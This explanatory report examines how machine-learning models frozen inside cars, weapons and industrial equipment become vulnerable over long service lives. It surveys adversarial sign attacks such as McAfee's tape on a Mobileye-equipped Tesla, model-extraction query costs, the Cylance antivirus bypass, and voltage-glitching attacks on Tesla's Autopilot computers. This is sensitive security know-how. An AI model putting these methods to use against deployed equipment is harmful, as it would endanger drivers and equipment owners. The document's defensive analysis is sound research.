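# Keeping AI models robust when they are frozen inside long-lived equipment

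## What is a frozen model in fielded equipment, and why does time favor its attackers?

A frozen model is a machine-learning model whose internal numbers change only when someone deliberately updates it. Such models now run inside fielded equipment, meaning vehicles, weapons, sensors and industrial machines already in service outside the maker's control. This equipment often stays in service for a decade or more, and some military aircraft for over sixty years, so anyone who wants to defeat the model can use that time to study it.

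### A road-sign reader, from training to the road

One example is a camera system that reads road signs. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) built a small one for their experiments in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*. They started from a public collection of more than 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs, sorted into 43 kinds, and shrank each photograph to 32 by 32 pixels. They used 34,799 pictures for training, 4,410 for checking the result, and 12,630 for later tests. During training, the network labels a picture, and a program compares that label with the correct one and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. This process repeats many times. After training, the network labeled 96.64% of the checking pictures correctly.

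Judging by the layer sizes that Song and colleagues list, their network has between 1 and 2.5 million weights, which fit in a file of under ten megabytes. Models in production cars are usually much larger, but they are also stored as files. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design has a working copy.

In a real car, the sign reader is one component among several. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how cameras and other sensors capture the surroundings, software filters and synchronizes the readings, and machine-learning models find and classify the objects in them, then pass the results to the software that plans and controls the car's movement. Before sale, the maker tests the system and obtains any approval the law requires, then loads the same weights into every car of that type. Those cars form a fleet.

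From then on, the car's own computer uses the fixed weights to turn each new image into a label, a process engineers call inference. The maker could in principle run the model on a distant server instead. *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2023) points out that a remotely served model works only while there is a connection, which rules it out for much military use. Cars have a similar problem, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 meters every second and cannot wait for a phone signal to identify a sign.

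### Why makers freeze models

In the ordinary practice that Song and colleagues describe, a factory model goes into the whole product line and stays unchanged until the next software upgrade. They attribute this partly to the considerable expertise and fine-tuning that training requires. As an alternative, they propose a design in which the car's computer trains new versions while it is idle.

Predictability probably matters more. A test result applies only to the weights that the engineers tested. Retraining can shift a model's outputs on inputs that nobody was checking, so if a car kept learning on its own, the evidence for its safety would gradually stop applying to it. Two cars that left the factory identical would also start to behave differently, which would make faults harder to trace. Where an authority has approved the equipment, a change may require another approval.

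Industrial machinery adds practical obstacles to updating. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computers that run physical processes. Some of these must respond in a fixed, repeatable way within strict time limits. Before an update is installed, the vendor and the user both need to test it thoroughly, the owner has to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead, and the system may need revalidation. Many controllers have too little memory and computing power for anything beyond their original job, and some are in remote places that are hard to reach. NIST was describing control software in general, not AI, but a model that runs on such a machine is subject to the same constraints.

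By contrast, Cruickshank and Kohtz, who are US Army officers, argue that military units should retrain models close to where they use them, since retraining ideally changes only the weights and not the code. Soldiers without advanced degrees could learn to follow a retraining procedure that someone else has written, but Cruickshank and Kohtz want a seasoned data scientist to design the tests for the retrained model. On their account, establishing that new weights are good is harder than producing them and requires scarcer skills.

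### What attackers make, and what access they need

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The standard example is a road sign with a few small stickers on it, which a driver reads correctly but a car's camera system misreads. Let *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) be the label that a model with weights θ gives to a picture *x*, and let *y* be the correct label. The altered picture *x′* = *x* + δ is an adversarial example if *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x′*) ≠ *y*. Attackers usually want the alteration δ to be small, so that people do not notice it. Whether a picture is adversarial depends on the weights θ, so an alteration that causes an error in one model may have no effect on another.

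Such alterations work on real roads as well as on image files. Song and colleagues cite a demonstration in which small stickers on the road surface misled the lane detector of Tesla's Autopilot and directed the car toward the opposite lane. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used only reflected sunlight to make a sign classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h.

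How hard it is to find an alteration that works depends largely on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with query access can give the model inputs and observe its outputs or behavior, but can't see its weights. A car's owner has query access, for example, because they can drive past signs and watch which speed limit appears on the dashboard. Query access can be enough for an attack. Gupta and Passerone report that Liu and Hu, studying attackers who observe only a model's final output, designed an object that misled seven different 3D-recognition models.

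White-box access means having a model's weights and design. Someone who copies the model file from a car's computer has both, and can then run the model at home as often as they like, with nobody watching.

An attacker without the model file can work on a surrogate model, which is an approximate substitute for the target. For example, a sign reader that a student trains on public photographs could be a surrogate for the carmaker's. Surrogates are useful to attackers because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, which is called transfer. If a sticker designed against the student's model also fools the car, the attack has transferred. Model extraction means building an exact or approximate copy of a model that one was not given. A rival firm that records how a car classifies thousands of signs, and trains its own network to produce the same outputs, has extracted an approximate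 copy.

Song and colleagues measured transfer by making adversarial examples against one base model and trying them on newly trained models. The examples fooled the new models between 7% and 17% of the time. The networks were small and the pictures simple (handwritten digits, tiny photographs and the German signs), so the rates may differ for a production car. Still, the results suggest that changing a model's weights makes an attack much less effective but doesn't stop it.

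### The defender commits once

Song and colleagues write that the usual way of deploying models "grants the attackers advantage of time." The maker chooses the weights and any protections built into them using what researchers know in the year of delivery. Much of the surrounding plan is fixed even earlier. Cruickshank and Kohtz cite a 2003 estimate for US defense programs that nearly 85% of operating and support costs are already determined when officials approve the requirements, though less than 10% of the life-cycle money has been spent by then.

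The attacker's position improves over the same years. More units turn up on the used market, in scrapyards or on battlefields. Because the weights do not change, an observation made in the first year is still valid in the tenth and can be combined with everything learned since. Once a copy of the weights gets out, it cannot be recalled. Attackers can also use newly published research instead of inventing their own methods. Many of the attacks in Gupta and Passerone's survey, on cameras, laser scanners and infrared detectors, appeared after 2019. An attacker can now try any of these on a model frozen that year, whose designers could not have tested against them.

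Over time, attackers also learn how the protections work. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the secret key. Song and colleagues argue that many defenses against adversarial examples break this rule because they work only while the attacker doesn't know about them. An attacker who obtains the hardened model and learns how the hardening works can design new attacks around it. A cloud service can respond by changing its model the same week, but a carmaker has to get the new model to every car.

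The shared model makes all of this worse. Every car in the fleet runs the same weights, so an adversarial example that works on one should work on the others, and a leak from any single unit exposes them all. A rough calculation, with an invented number, gives an idea of the scale. Suppose each car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving up its weights to someone hostile, independently of the rest. Over ten years the chance for one particular car is about one in 100,000. For a fleet of a million cars, the chance of at least one leak in the first year alone is

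1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%,

and over ten years it is above 99.9%. A protection that is excellent for the single unit can still be poor for the fleet.

When cars share a model, an attacker can buy a car of the same type as the victim's and take it apart at leisure, without ever going near the victim's car. Song and colleagues accept that if each car had its own private model, the attacker would need physical access to the victim's car, and anyone with that access could do harm more directly, such as by cutting the brakes. All of this is reasoning about what the usual deployment makes possible, not a count of attacks on real fleets.

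### Drift, where nobody is attacking

Models also get worse without an attacker, as the world becomes less like their training data. This is called drift. If a country redesigns its speed-limit signs, for example, a frozen model will not have been trained on the new ones. Cruickshank and Kohtz give a military example, in which a model that detects vehicles from the ground can fail just because the background changes from city to countryside. A new sensor can have the same effect, because it produces slightly different images of the same scene.

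Drift, unlike an attack, is not deliberate. It affects whatever inputs the changed world supplies, and anyone measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs will usually notice it. An attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails and can hold them back until they are worth using. Meanwhile the model may score as well as ever on everyday signs, so good monitoring figures are weak evidence that nobody has found a way to fool it. In some fields, drift and attack are harder to separate. Cruickshank and Kohtz mention credit fraud detection, where the data keep changing because the people behind them are adversaries.

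Frozen weights cannot adapt to drift or to attackers, so both call for updates. According to Cruickshank and Kohtz, some models need retraining daily and others only monthly or yearly, and a military unit's surroundings could change enough to require it several times within one operation. Fresh data from the changed world may be enough to correct for drift, but an update against an attacker has to do more, since the same attacker will go on to study the new version.

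### How long the equipment lasts

S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) puts the average age of light vehicles in the United States at 12.8 years, and of passenger cars at 14.5. A Toyota executive quoted in Kirchner's *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (2026) said the overall figure had reached a record 13 years by December 2026. These are ages of cars still in use, so full lifespans are longer. S&P Global Mobility also gives a scrappage rate of 4.5% a year. If that rate applied equally to every car, half of one year's production would still be on the road after 15 years. Since owners mostly scrap old cars, the true halfway point probably comes later. For Great Britain, LSE's *Battery-powered electric vehicles now match petrol and diesel counterparts for longevity* (2025) estimates lifespan directly, at 18.4 years for battery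 electric cars, about the same as for petrol cars.

Industrial control equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, by NIST's estimate, against three to five for ordinary office computing.

Military platforms last longest. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955 with a projected life of 20 years. The US Air Force received its last one in 1962 and now intends to fly the remaining 76 through the 2050s, according to *B-52 Bomber* (2026), a report by the congressional auditor, GAO. In 2025, Air Force fighters averaged 27.7 years old and Navy and Marine Corps fighters 14.7, according to *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*, a study by Congress's budget office, CBO. CBO expects the 605 F-16s still flying in 2040 to average 48 years old. GAO (2026) puts the end of the newer F-35's program life at 2088.

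An old airframe can carry new electronics. The Air Force has 13 modernization programs under way on the B-52, including a new radar, and a platform that lasts this long could go through many AI models. But replacement is slow. GAO found the radar program more than three years behind schedule.

Deep learning in its present form is young by comparison. Deep neural networks came to dominate image recognition after one of them, AlexNet, won a major international competition by a wide margin in 2012. Researchers first described adversarial examples against such networks in 2013, about when the average car now on American roads was built. Few cars of that age contain a deep network, so there is hardly any experience of what happens to one over a full service life. If a car built today lasts 18 years, it will still be in use in 2044, and its service life will be longer than the time deep networks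 have so far dominated image recognition.

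## What can an adversary learn by probing equipment over the years?

An adversary who has bought a car or captured a drone can query its model for as long as the machine works. Over years of experiments, they might find inputs that make the model fail, or collect enough examples to train a copy of it. Researchers have found such inputs for several commercial products. Most of the models they have copied were in online services or were small laboratory networks.

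### What a query looks like on a machine

Research on model extraction developed around online services. A customer sends in a picture and gets back a label, often with a score for each possible label, such as 0.91 for "30 km/h" and 0.06 for "80 km/h". The scores help someone copy the model because they show how close it came to a different answer. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting the data that people send to models, explains that scores carry more information per query than bare labels, so copying from labels alone can take more queries. Researchers call the label-only case the hard-label setting.

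An adversary watching a car's dashboard gets less than one label per image. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the sign readers in four car models and first had to work out what the dashboards were showing. Three of the cars could read speed limits, and they displayed a new limit only when the car was halfway past the sign, not when the camera detected it. The team also showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. The dashboard therefore shows the whole system's output over the approach, not the model's output for each image.

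Carmakers were already combining sign readers with map data in 2020, according to Fortune (2020), so a correct speed limit on the dashboard could come from the map rather than the camera. Other equipment reveals less. With automatic braking, an observer sees only whether the car brakes, and the cause might be the camera, the radar or the software that combines them. An alarm on an industrial machine shows only that some reading crossed a threshold.

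The adversary also has less control over the input than a customer of an online service, who chooses the exact value of every pixel. To test a car, the adversary has to print or build an object, which the camera records through a lens, in the available light, from a distance that keeps changing.

### Why query limits protect a server but not a car

Users of an online model reach it through the company that runs it, so the company can charge for each query, cap the number per day, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers on copying models and preventing it. They class monitoring as a reactive defense because it can alert the owner that someone is copying or has copied the model, but cannot protect the model by itself. Customers can also spread their queries over many accounts,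 and this threat motivates the defense in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026).

These measures do little to protect a car that someone else owns. The owner can show it the same altered sign a thousand times, and if the car is offline, the maker will never know. A maker could build a query limit into the car, but a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour in normal driving. Any limit low enough to hinder an attacker would soon stop the car from reading signs.

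A connected car could send its maker a log, and a car that meets the same stop sign forty times in an afternoon would stand out. But the owner can disconnect the car before probing it, and a captured military vehicle is unlikely to report to its maker. Monitoring may still catch careless attackers or show that a known trick is spreading on public roads, though it probably won't catch someone who works in a private garage.

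The adversary therefore has less speed and detail than the user of an online service, but more privacy and almost unlimited time. Whether this is better for the adversary depends on how many queries the attack needs.

### Matching the task or matching the target

A copier can have either of two aims. The copy may need to do the target's job well, which researchers measure by its accuracy, or to give the same outputs as the target, including the wrong ones, which they call fidelity. If *f* is the target, *g* the copy and *y* the correct label for an input *x*, then

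accuracy = Pr[*g*(*x*) = *y*] and fidelity = Pr[*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)],

where *x* comes from some agreed collection of test inputs. Suppose a car's model misreads a muddy 30 km/h sign as 80. A copy that reads the sign correctly gains accuracy and loses fidelity. A rival firm that wants a working sign reader would be happy with that copy. Someone who wants to predict the car's mistakes would not.

On ordinary inputs, the two measures must be close. If the target and the copy each label 95% of the test pictures correctly, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 90% of them. This guarantee does not cover deliberately altered pictures, which are the ones an attacker cares about.

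Published fidelity figures therefore depend heavily on the test inputs, and authors define the word differently. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how to design and evaluate extraction attacks, measures fidelity on a particular kind of input, usually the kind the target was built for. It calls a copy "functionally equivalent" only if it gives the same predictions as the target on every possible input. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* defines fidelity more strictly, requiring the copy to match the target even on adversarial examples.

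An attacker often doesn't need a close copy of the model, because adversarial examples that fool one model can also fool another. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on the outputs of an online image classifier and used it to make adversarial examples against that classifier. An attacker can also skip the queries and use a surrogate trained on public data, as in most of the tests on commercial cars described below.

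### More queries do not always make a better copy

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* measures an attacker's capabilities mainly by the query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker makes. By that measure, an adversary with ten years to probe a car should be formidable.

More queries do not reliably produce a better copy, though, at least with language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared four ways of copying a language model, with budgets from 100 queries to as many as 10,000. As the budget grew, the copy's ability stayed level under one method, improved slightly under another, and declined under the other two, in one case most sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. For two of the methods, fidelity also fell steeply at the largest budget. According to the study, the differences come from how each method chooses its queries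 and trains on the answers. Image classifiers may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that an adversary's copy keeps improving just because the equipment stays in service.

### The limits of exact recovery

A few research groups, many of them cryptographers, have the more ambitious aim of computing the weights from the model's answers, as if the weights were a secret key. They want a copy that is equivalent to the original, or nearly so. An adversary who did this to a fielded model would have white-box access without opening the equipment.

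Carlini and colleagues made the first big advance in 2020, when they recovered a digit-reading network with 100,000 weights using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods of that generation failed in practice beyond a network's third layer. The paper's own attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons each, and the copies were within 0.04% of the original's output on 73% of the input space. The attacker had to know the network's design, be able to feed it any numbers and read its complete numerical output. The network also had to compute with 64-bit precision.

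A car's owner would not see the model's numerical output, so the hard-label results are closer to the owner's situation. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues published a hard-label attack and argued that the effort it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the network, which in principle keeps it manageable. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this does not always hold, because a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and the most direct way around it becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed another way to recover such neurons.

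The same team has since produced the strongest hard-label result so far. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered trained networks from start to finish using only their output labels. The networks classified small pictures of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, with about 14,000 weights in total. The attack found every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not pictures.

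Each four-layer network took about 5.3 billion queries, and each six-layer one took 106 billion. At 30 pictures a second without a pause, that would be five and a half years for a four-layer network and more than a century for a six-layer one. An owner who drove past one sign every ten seconds would need about 1,700 years for a four-layer network. These networks have roughly a hundredth as many weights as the small sign reader that Song and colleagues built.

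*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed another assumption, that the attacker knows the network's design in advance. Its attack targets small convolutional networks, long the standard type for images. When the attacker could read the numerical outputs, extracting a network with two convolutional layers took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. The attack also recovered the designs in the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sped up hard-label recovery by several orders of magnitude, with tests that included LeNet-5, a digit reader from the 1990s.

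The need for high precision remains a serious obstacle for attackers. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that these attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and rather small, simple networks, and do not apply to the larger 16-bit image models in their study. Equipment makers often choose low precision anyway, to save power and memory.

Rounding a model's outputs does not give makers the same protection, because attackers have adapted to it, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) recounts. The paper also breaks TraintoDefend, a way of training networks to resist exact recovery, which was until then the only defense researchers believed effective.

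Nobody has published an exact recovery of a full-sized vision model through a vehicle's camera and dashboard, and judging by the query counts, nobody seems close. But in six years, about half the average age of an American car, researchers went from recovering three layers using numerical outputs to recovering six using labels alone. It would therefore be rash to promise that a model frozen today will resist such attacks until the last unit containing it goes out of service.

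An attacker also has little need for an exact copy of the model. Qaiss and colleagues, who studied power measurements rather than queries, found that an approximate copy took orders of magnitude fewer measurements than an exact one. They note that an approximate copy may be enough to make adversarial examples.

### The Mobileye camera in 2016 Teslas

Some researchers have tested adversarial signs on cars that anyone can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial sign reader, and found that it worked consistently in real driving conditions.

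McAfee, a computer-security company, reported the best-known case in early 2020. Its researchers tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which had a camera system from the supplier Mobileye with a chip called EyeQ3. Without access to Mobileye's model, they developed stickers to fool their own image classifier, then tried them on the Teslas, where they worked almost immediately. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85. The team then removed stickers one at a time and found that a single strip of black tape about two inches long was enough. The project took 18 months, though the final materials cost almost nothing.

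In one test the cruise control acted on the misread sign, and the car began to accelerate toward 85 mph before the driver braked. This seemed possible only with the first version of that cruise control, and only if the driver switched it on in a particular way. One of the researchers told Fortune it was quite unlikely that anyone would try this on real roads before cars became truly autonomous. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, and that the system was meant to assist a driver.

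McAfee told Tesla about the problem on September 27, 2019, and Mobileye on October 3. Both companies welcomed the research, but when McAfee published it, neither had said it planned to fix the existing system. In effect, the fix came in newer products. Mobileye said more recent versions of its camera handled such cases, and a 2020 vehicle with the latest version did not misread the sign in McAfee's very limited tests. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, as CBS News reported, and its newest cars did not seem to read traffic signs at all.

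That left owners of the older Teslas with a known weakness and no announced repair. McAfee said the vulnerable version still made up a sizeable share of Teslas in use. If owners scrapped 2016 cars at the average American rate of 4.5% a year, about 63% would still be on the road in 2026.

A supplier may not fix a weakness if it doesn't accept that anything is wrong. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes experiments in which a drone projected a picture of a traffic sign and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance unit, announced it as real. Mobileye's executives told Ars Technica, for its article *Signs from above*, that this involved no exploit, vulnerability or flaw. They counted an input as spoofing only if a person would not be expected to recognize it as an attack. Mobileye had earlier replied to McAfee that the altered sign could also fool people. Under these two replies,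 the company would have to treat only a narrow class of inputs as a defect of the camera.

### Four newer cars

McAfee and the other early teams each tested very few vehicles, so their results could have been specific to one product. Wang and colleagues ran a broader test, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They had no access to the AI models in the cars, so they designed altered signs to fool two public image detectors, using three attack methods from earlier papers. All the attacks aimed to hide a STOP sign or a 25 mph sign from the car.

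This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, and the team tried each one three times. The attack failed every time in 28 of them. The other two succeeded every time, both on the same car, which missed the STOP sign in all six runs but still read the altered speed-limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for the same attacks transferred between academic models.

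The cars' memory for signs probably explains part of the gap. Earlier papers usually counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked. But a car that remembers signs needs to detect a sign only once, so a hiding attack has to work every time the car has a chance to detect it. If the car has five chances and the attack works half the time on each, independently of the others, it hides the sign with probability 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. When Wang and colleagues rescored published attacks to account for memory, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even where the attacker had white-box access.

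Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed had it. The choice of surrogate must matter too. One of the two successful attacks worked only when designed against the first public detector, and the other worked only when designed against the second. Success on academic models was also a poor predictor of success on the cars. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that worked.

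These results are less reassuring for makers than the average suggests. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, and memory makes fake-sign attacks easier. With the same five chances and 50% success on each, a car would register a fake sign about 97% of the time. The low average mainly hinders an attacker who gets a single try on an unfamiliar car. Someone who owns the same model can test thirty altered signs in private and use the two that work against the rest of the fleet.

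Commercial systems are not always harder to fool than laboratory ones. The STOP-sign reader that failed was fooled more reliably than the academic models in the original papers, and McAfee needed several stickers to fool its own classifier but only a strip of tape to fool the Tesla. The tests on the four cars took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop parking structure, so they don't show what happens at night or at normal speeds.

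Wang and colleagues reported the failure to the manufacturer of the affected car. Under their agreement with the companies, they named five possible models but did not reveal which four they had tested or which one had failed. This protects the manufacturer and may make the attack harder to copy. But owners of the five models cannot tell from the study whether their car is the vulnerable one, or whether a later update has fixed the flaw.

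### The Cylance antivirus bypass

A maker can respond much faster when its software runs on connected office computers. Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. On July 18, 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could make this network classify malicious programs as harmless by adding text to them. Skylight had more than query access, because customers install the product on their own machines and Skylight had studied the product itself. It did not warn Cylance before publishing, according to Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*.

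The bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files in the published tests and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to security flaws, judged in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that an attacker would need little effort in either case.

BlackBerry Cylance made its first fix within three days. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced on July 21 that it had corrected the part of the product that scored files on the company's servers, and that new software would reach customers' computers over the next few days. It also disputed Skylight's description of the method as a universal bypass. Tesla, by comparison, had known about its problem for almost five months when McAfee published the Tesla findings.

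Cylance had several advantages over a carmaker. Part of its model ran on its own servers, and it could update customers' machines automatically, without a workshop visit. A bad update could cause false alarms or let malware through, whereas a bad update to a car could make it run a stop sign.

Cylance blocked the published trick within three days, but probably did not fix the underlying weakness. It added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features, and it advised customers to keep other defenses in place. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight researcher Ashkenazy said a real solution would require choosing new features, retraining the model and validating it rigorously.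 Ashkenazy contrasted this with older antivirus products, whose makers can respond to a new threat by sending out a new signature.

Even the quick patch reached only some machines. The CERT Coordination Center wrote that products that had connected to Cylance's services since July 21 should have installed it silently. A computer that stayed offline, as many in factories do, would have kept the old model after the method for fooling it had become public.

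## How do copies leak from equipment, and how well do hardware protections work?

Reconstructing a model from its answers takes a great many queries, but a machine's owner may not need them, because the weights are already inside the machine. Researchers have published three ways to extract them. An attacker can read the model file from storage, or from memory while the model is running. If the maker has locked the storage, the attacker can try to break the device's boot protection, which controls what software it will run, and then read the files with the device's own privileges. An attacker can also measure physical traces of the computation, such as the power a chip draws, and calculate the weights from those.

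Some ways of copying a model from equipment are much harder than others. Researchers have read thousands of unprotected model files from phone apps. They have also broken into a few car computers but have not reported recovering a model from them. Using physical measurements, they have so far recovered only a small fraction of the weights of any realistically large network.

### Model files in phone apps

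Most of the evidence on stolen files comes from phones, because anyone can download an app and unpack it. In 2021, Sun and colleagues examined apps from three popular stores and found that between 34% and 76% of the models, depending on the store, had no protection, so anyone who unpacked one of these apps had the weights. One model appeared in more than 80 apps, which people had downloaded millions of times.

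Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, used the same tool on a newer collection of about 210,000 Android apps. The apps contained some 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. The tool could directly read 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones. These figures imply that an unprotected model appeared in about eight apps on average and a protected one in about four. Some of the widely copied models were presumably free ones that nobody had a reason to hide, so the lower percentage is probably the better guide to how often developers fail to protect their own models. Even so, the share that the tool could read rose between 2020 and 2023, while more protections were becoming available.

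The standard defense is to encrypt the model file so that only software with the right key can read it. Decryption takes little computing time. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds on a Google Pixel 6 phone, and a device can do this once, when it loads the model. Managing the keys is more work, because the maker has to create them, get them to the devices and keep attackers from finding them there.

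Encryption has two main limits that a stronger cipher would not remove. First, the device needs the key to run the model, so the key has to be stored on the device or sent to it. Sun and colleagues found keys in the same app packages as the models they were supposed to protect. Second, the device has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. Sun and colleagues recovered readable models from phone memory, even where developers had applied three layers of encryption. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would avoid the second limit, but Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for real applications.

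Some developers disguise the model instead. For example, they convert it into ordinary program code or strip out text that helps identify its parts. One research design, MMGuard, adds an extra input for a secret token, and a stolen model malfunctions without the token. These disguises mostly stop people who harvest models in bulk, but someone who wants a particular model can take the time to undo them.

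Reading a model from memory is also laborious. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models and got no complete, usable copies. Some apps blocked the tool, and others would not run the model without a phone number from a particular country or an account at a local bank. These obstacles have little to do with cryptography, and most would not hinder a car's owner, because the car's sign reader runs on every drive.

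### How far the phone evidence applies to vehicles

The percentages for phones are a poor guide to cars. An app developer releases the package publicly and depends on whatever protection the phone offers, while a carmaker can choose the chip, lock the storage and control every program that runs. There seems to be no comparable survey of vehicles. Phone researchers can automate their search, but researchers studying cars would have to buy and open each type and work through each new computer by hand.

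The limits of encryption also apply to cars, because a car that runs its model offline must hold the key, or something that yields it, and must have the weights in readable form when it uses them. The manual work deters attackers less than it seems, since they have to do it for only one car in the fleet. A thief who copies a car's sign reader also already knows that pictures go in and sign types come out, whereas a phone model, as Nayan and colleagues point out, can be useless to a thief who doesn't know what its inputs and outputs mean.

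### Secure boot and Tesla's Autopilot computer

Carmakers try to stop owners from reading the files. When a computer with secure boot starts, a small program built into the chip checks that the next piece of software carries the maker's digital signature. That software checks the piece after it, and so on until the whole system is running. If a signature is missing or wrong, the computer stops, so an owner can't simply load a program that copies the storage. Secure boot needs little computing power. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, cites an earlier survey that found secure boot workable even on very small chips that can't run more demanding protections.

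Hardware protections can fail at the chip itself. In a fault-injection attack, someone with physical access briefly disturbs the chip so that it makes a mistake, such as accepting software it should have rejected. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used such an attack to bypass the entire boot security of an Nvidia chip that Tesla had used in its Autopilot computer and Mercedes-Benz in its infotainment system. They extracted firmware and keys that the chip uses to decrypt later stages of its startup. Engineers had known about fault injection since the early 2000s, but the team remarked that vendors still seemed to forget about it.

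Tesla switched to a chip of its own design in 2019, with a computer called Hardware 3. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) presented a successful fault-injection attack on that computer too. In their announcement for CCC, a German hacker congress, they said they could extract "arbitrary code and user data" and several cryptographic keys. One of the keys is unique to each computer, which uses it to identify itself to Tesla's servers. In the same announcement, the researchers noted that the hardware protects Autopilot's code and machine-learning models from competitors, but they did not say that they had recovered any weights.

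Other accounts are consistent with this. According to SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'*, the team could view a video, with GPS coordinates, that the car's previous owner had deleted. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that the researchers obtained some proprietary Tesla material, but that encryption prevented them from accessing part of the data.

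The three doctoral students spent only a few hundred euros on tools for the attack and bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. The attack took them months, but Keysight, which sells test equipment and so has an interest in the conclusion, thought that any professional hardware-security laboratory could do the same with commercial equipment. Keysight was also surprised that the chip had no protection against fault injection, given what the computer does.

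Members of the team later examined Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that mostly the same attack worked and that Tesla had added no new protection against it. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one success every six seconds.

Their slides also describe how Tesla protects the weights. The car downloads them in encrypted form, and Tesla's servers supply the key, locked so that only that car's computer can open it. The chip decrypts the weights inside its neural-network processor's protected memory, and the readable weights never leave that memory. This is far more protection than a typical phone app gives its model. Yet Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key that encrypts the weights among the things an attacker can extract, while the chip's own root keys "seem to be safe". They warn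 that the attack threatens Tesla's weights in particular, but they do not report decrypting a model. They advise designers to keep keys in hardware slots, where the chip can use a key but no program can read it.

Locked hardware also hinders people with legitimate reasons to look inside. The TU Berlin researchers complained in their announcement that Autopilot's security keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help them investigate crashes. In one lawsuit, Tesla said that data about a crash could not be found. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked a hacker known as greentheonly for help, who found it within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot unit's storage, according to FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025). The hacker recovered crash data, not a model, but the case shows that at least one person outside Tesla could read the contents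 of such a unit.

### Flaws that last as long as the chip

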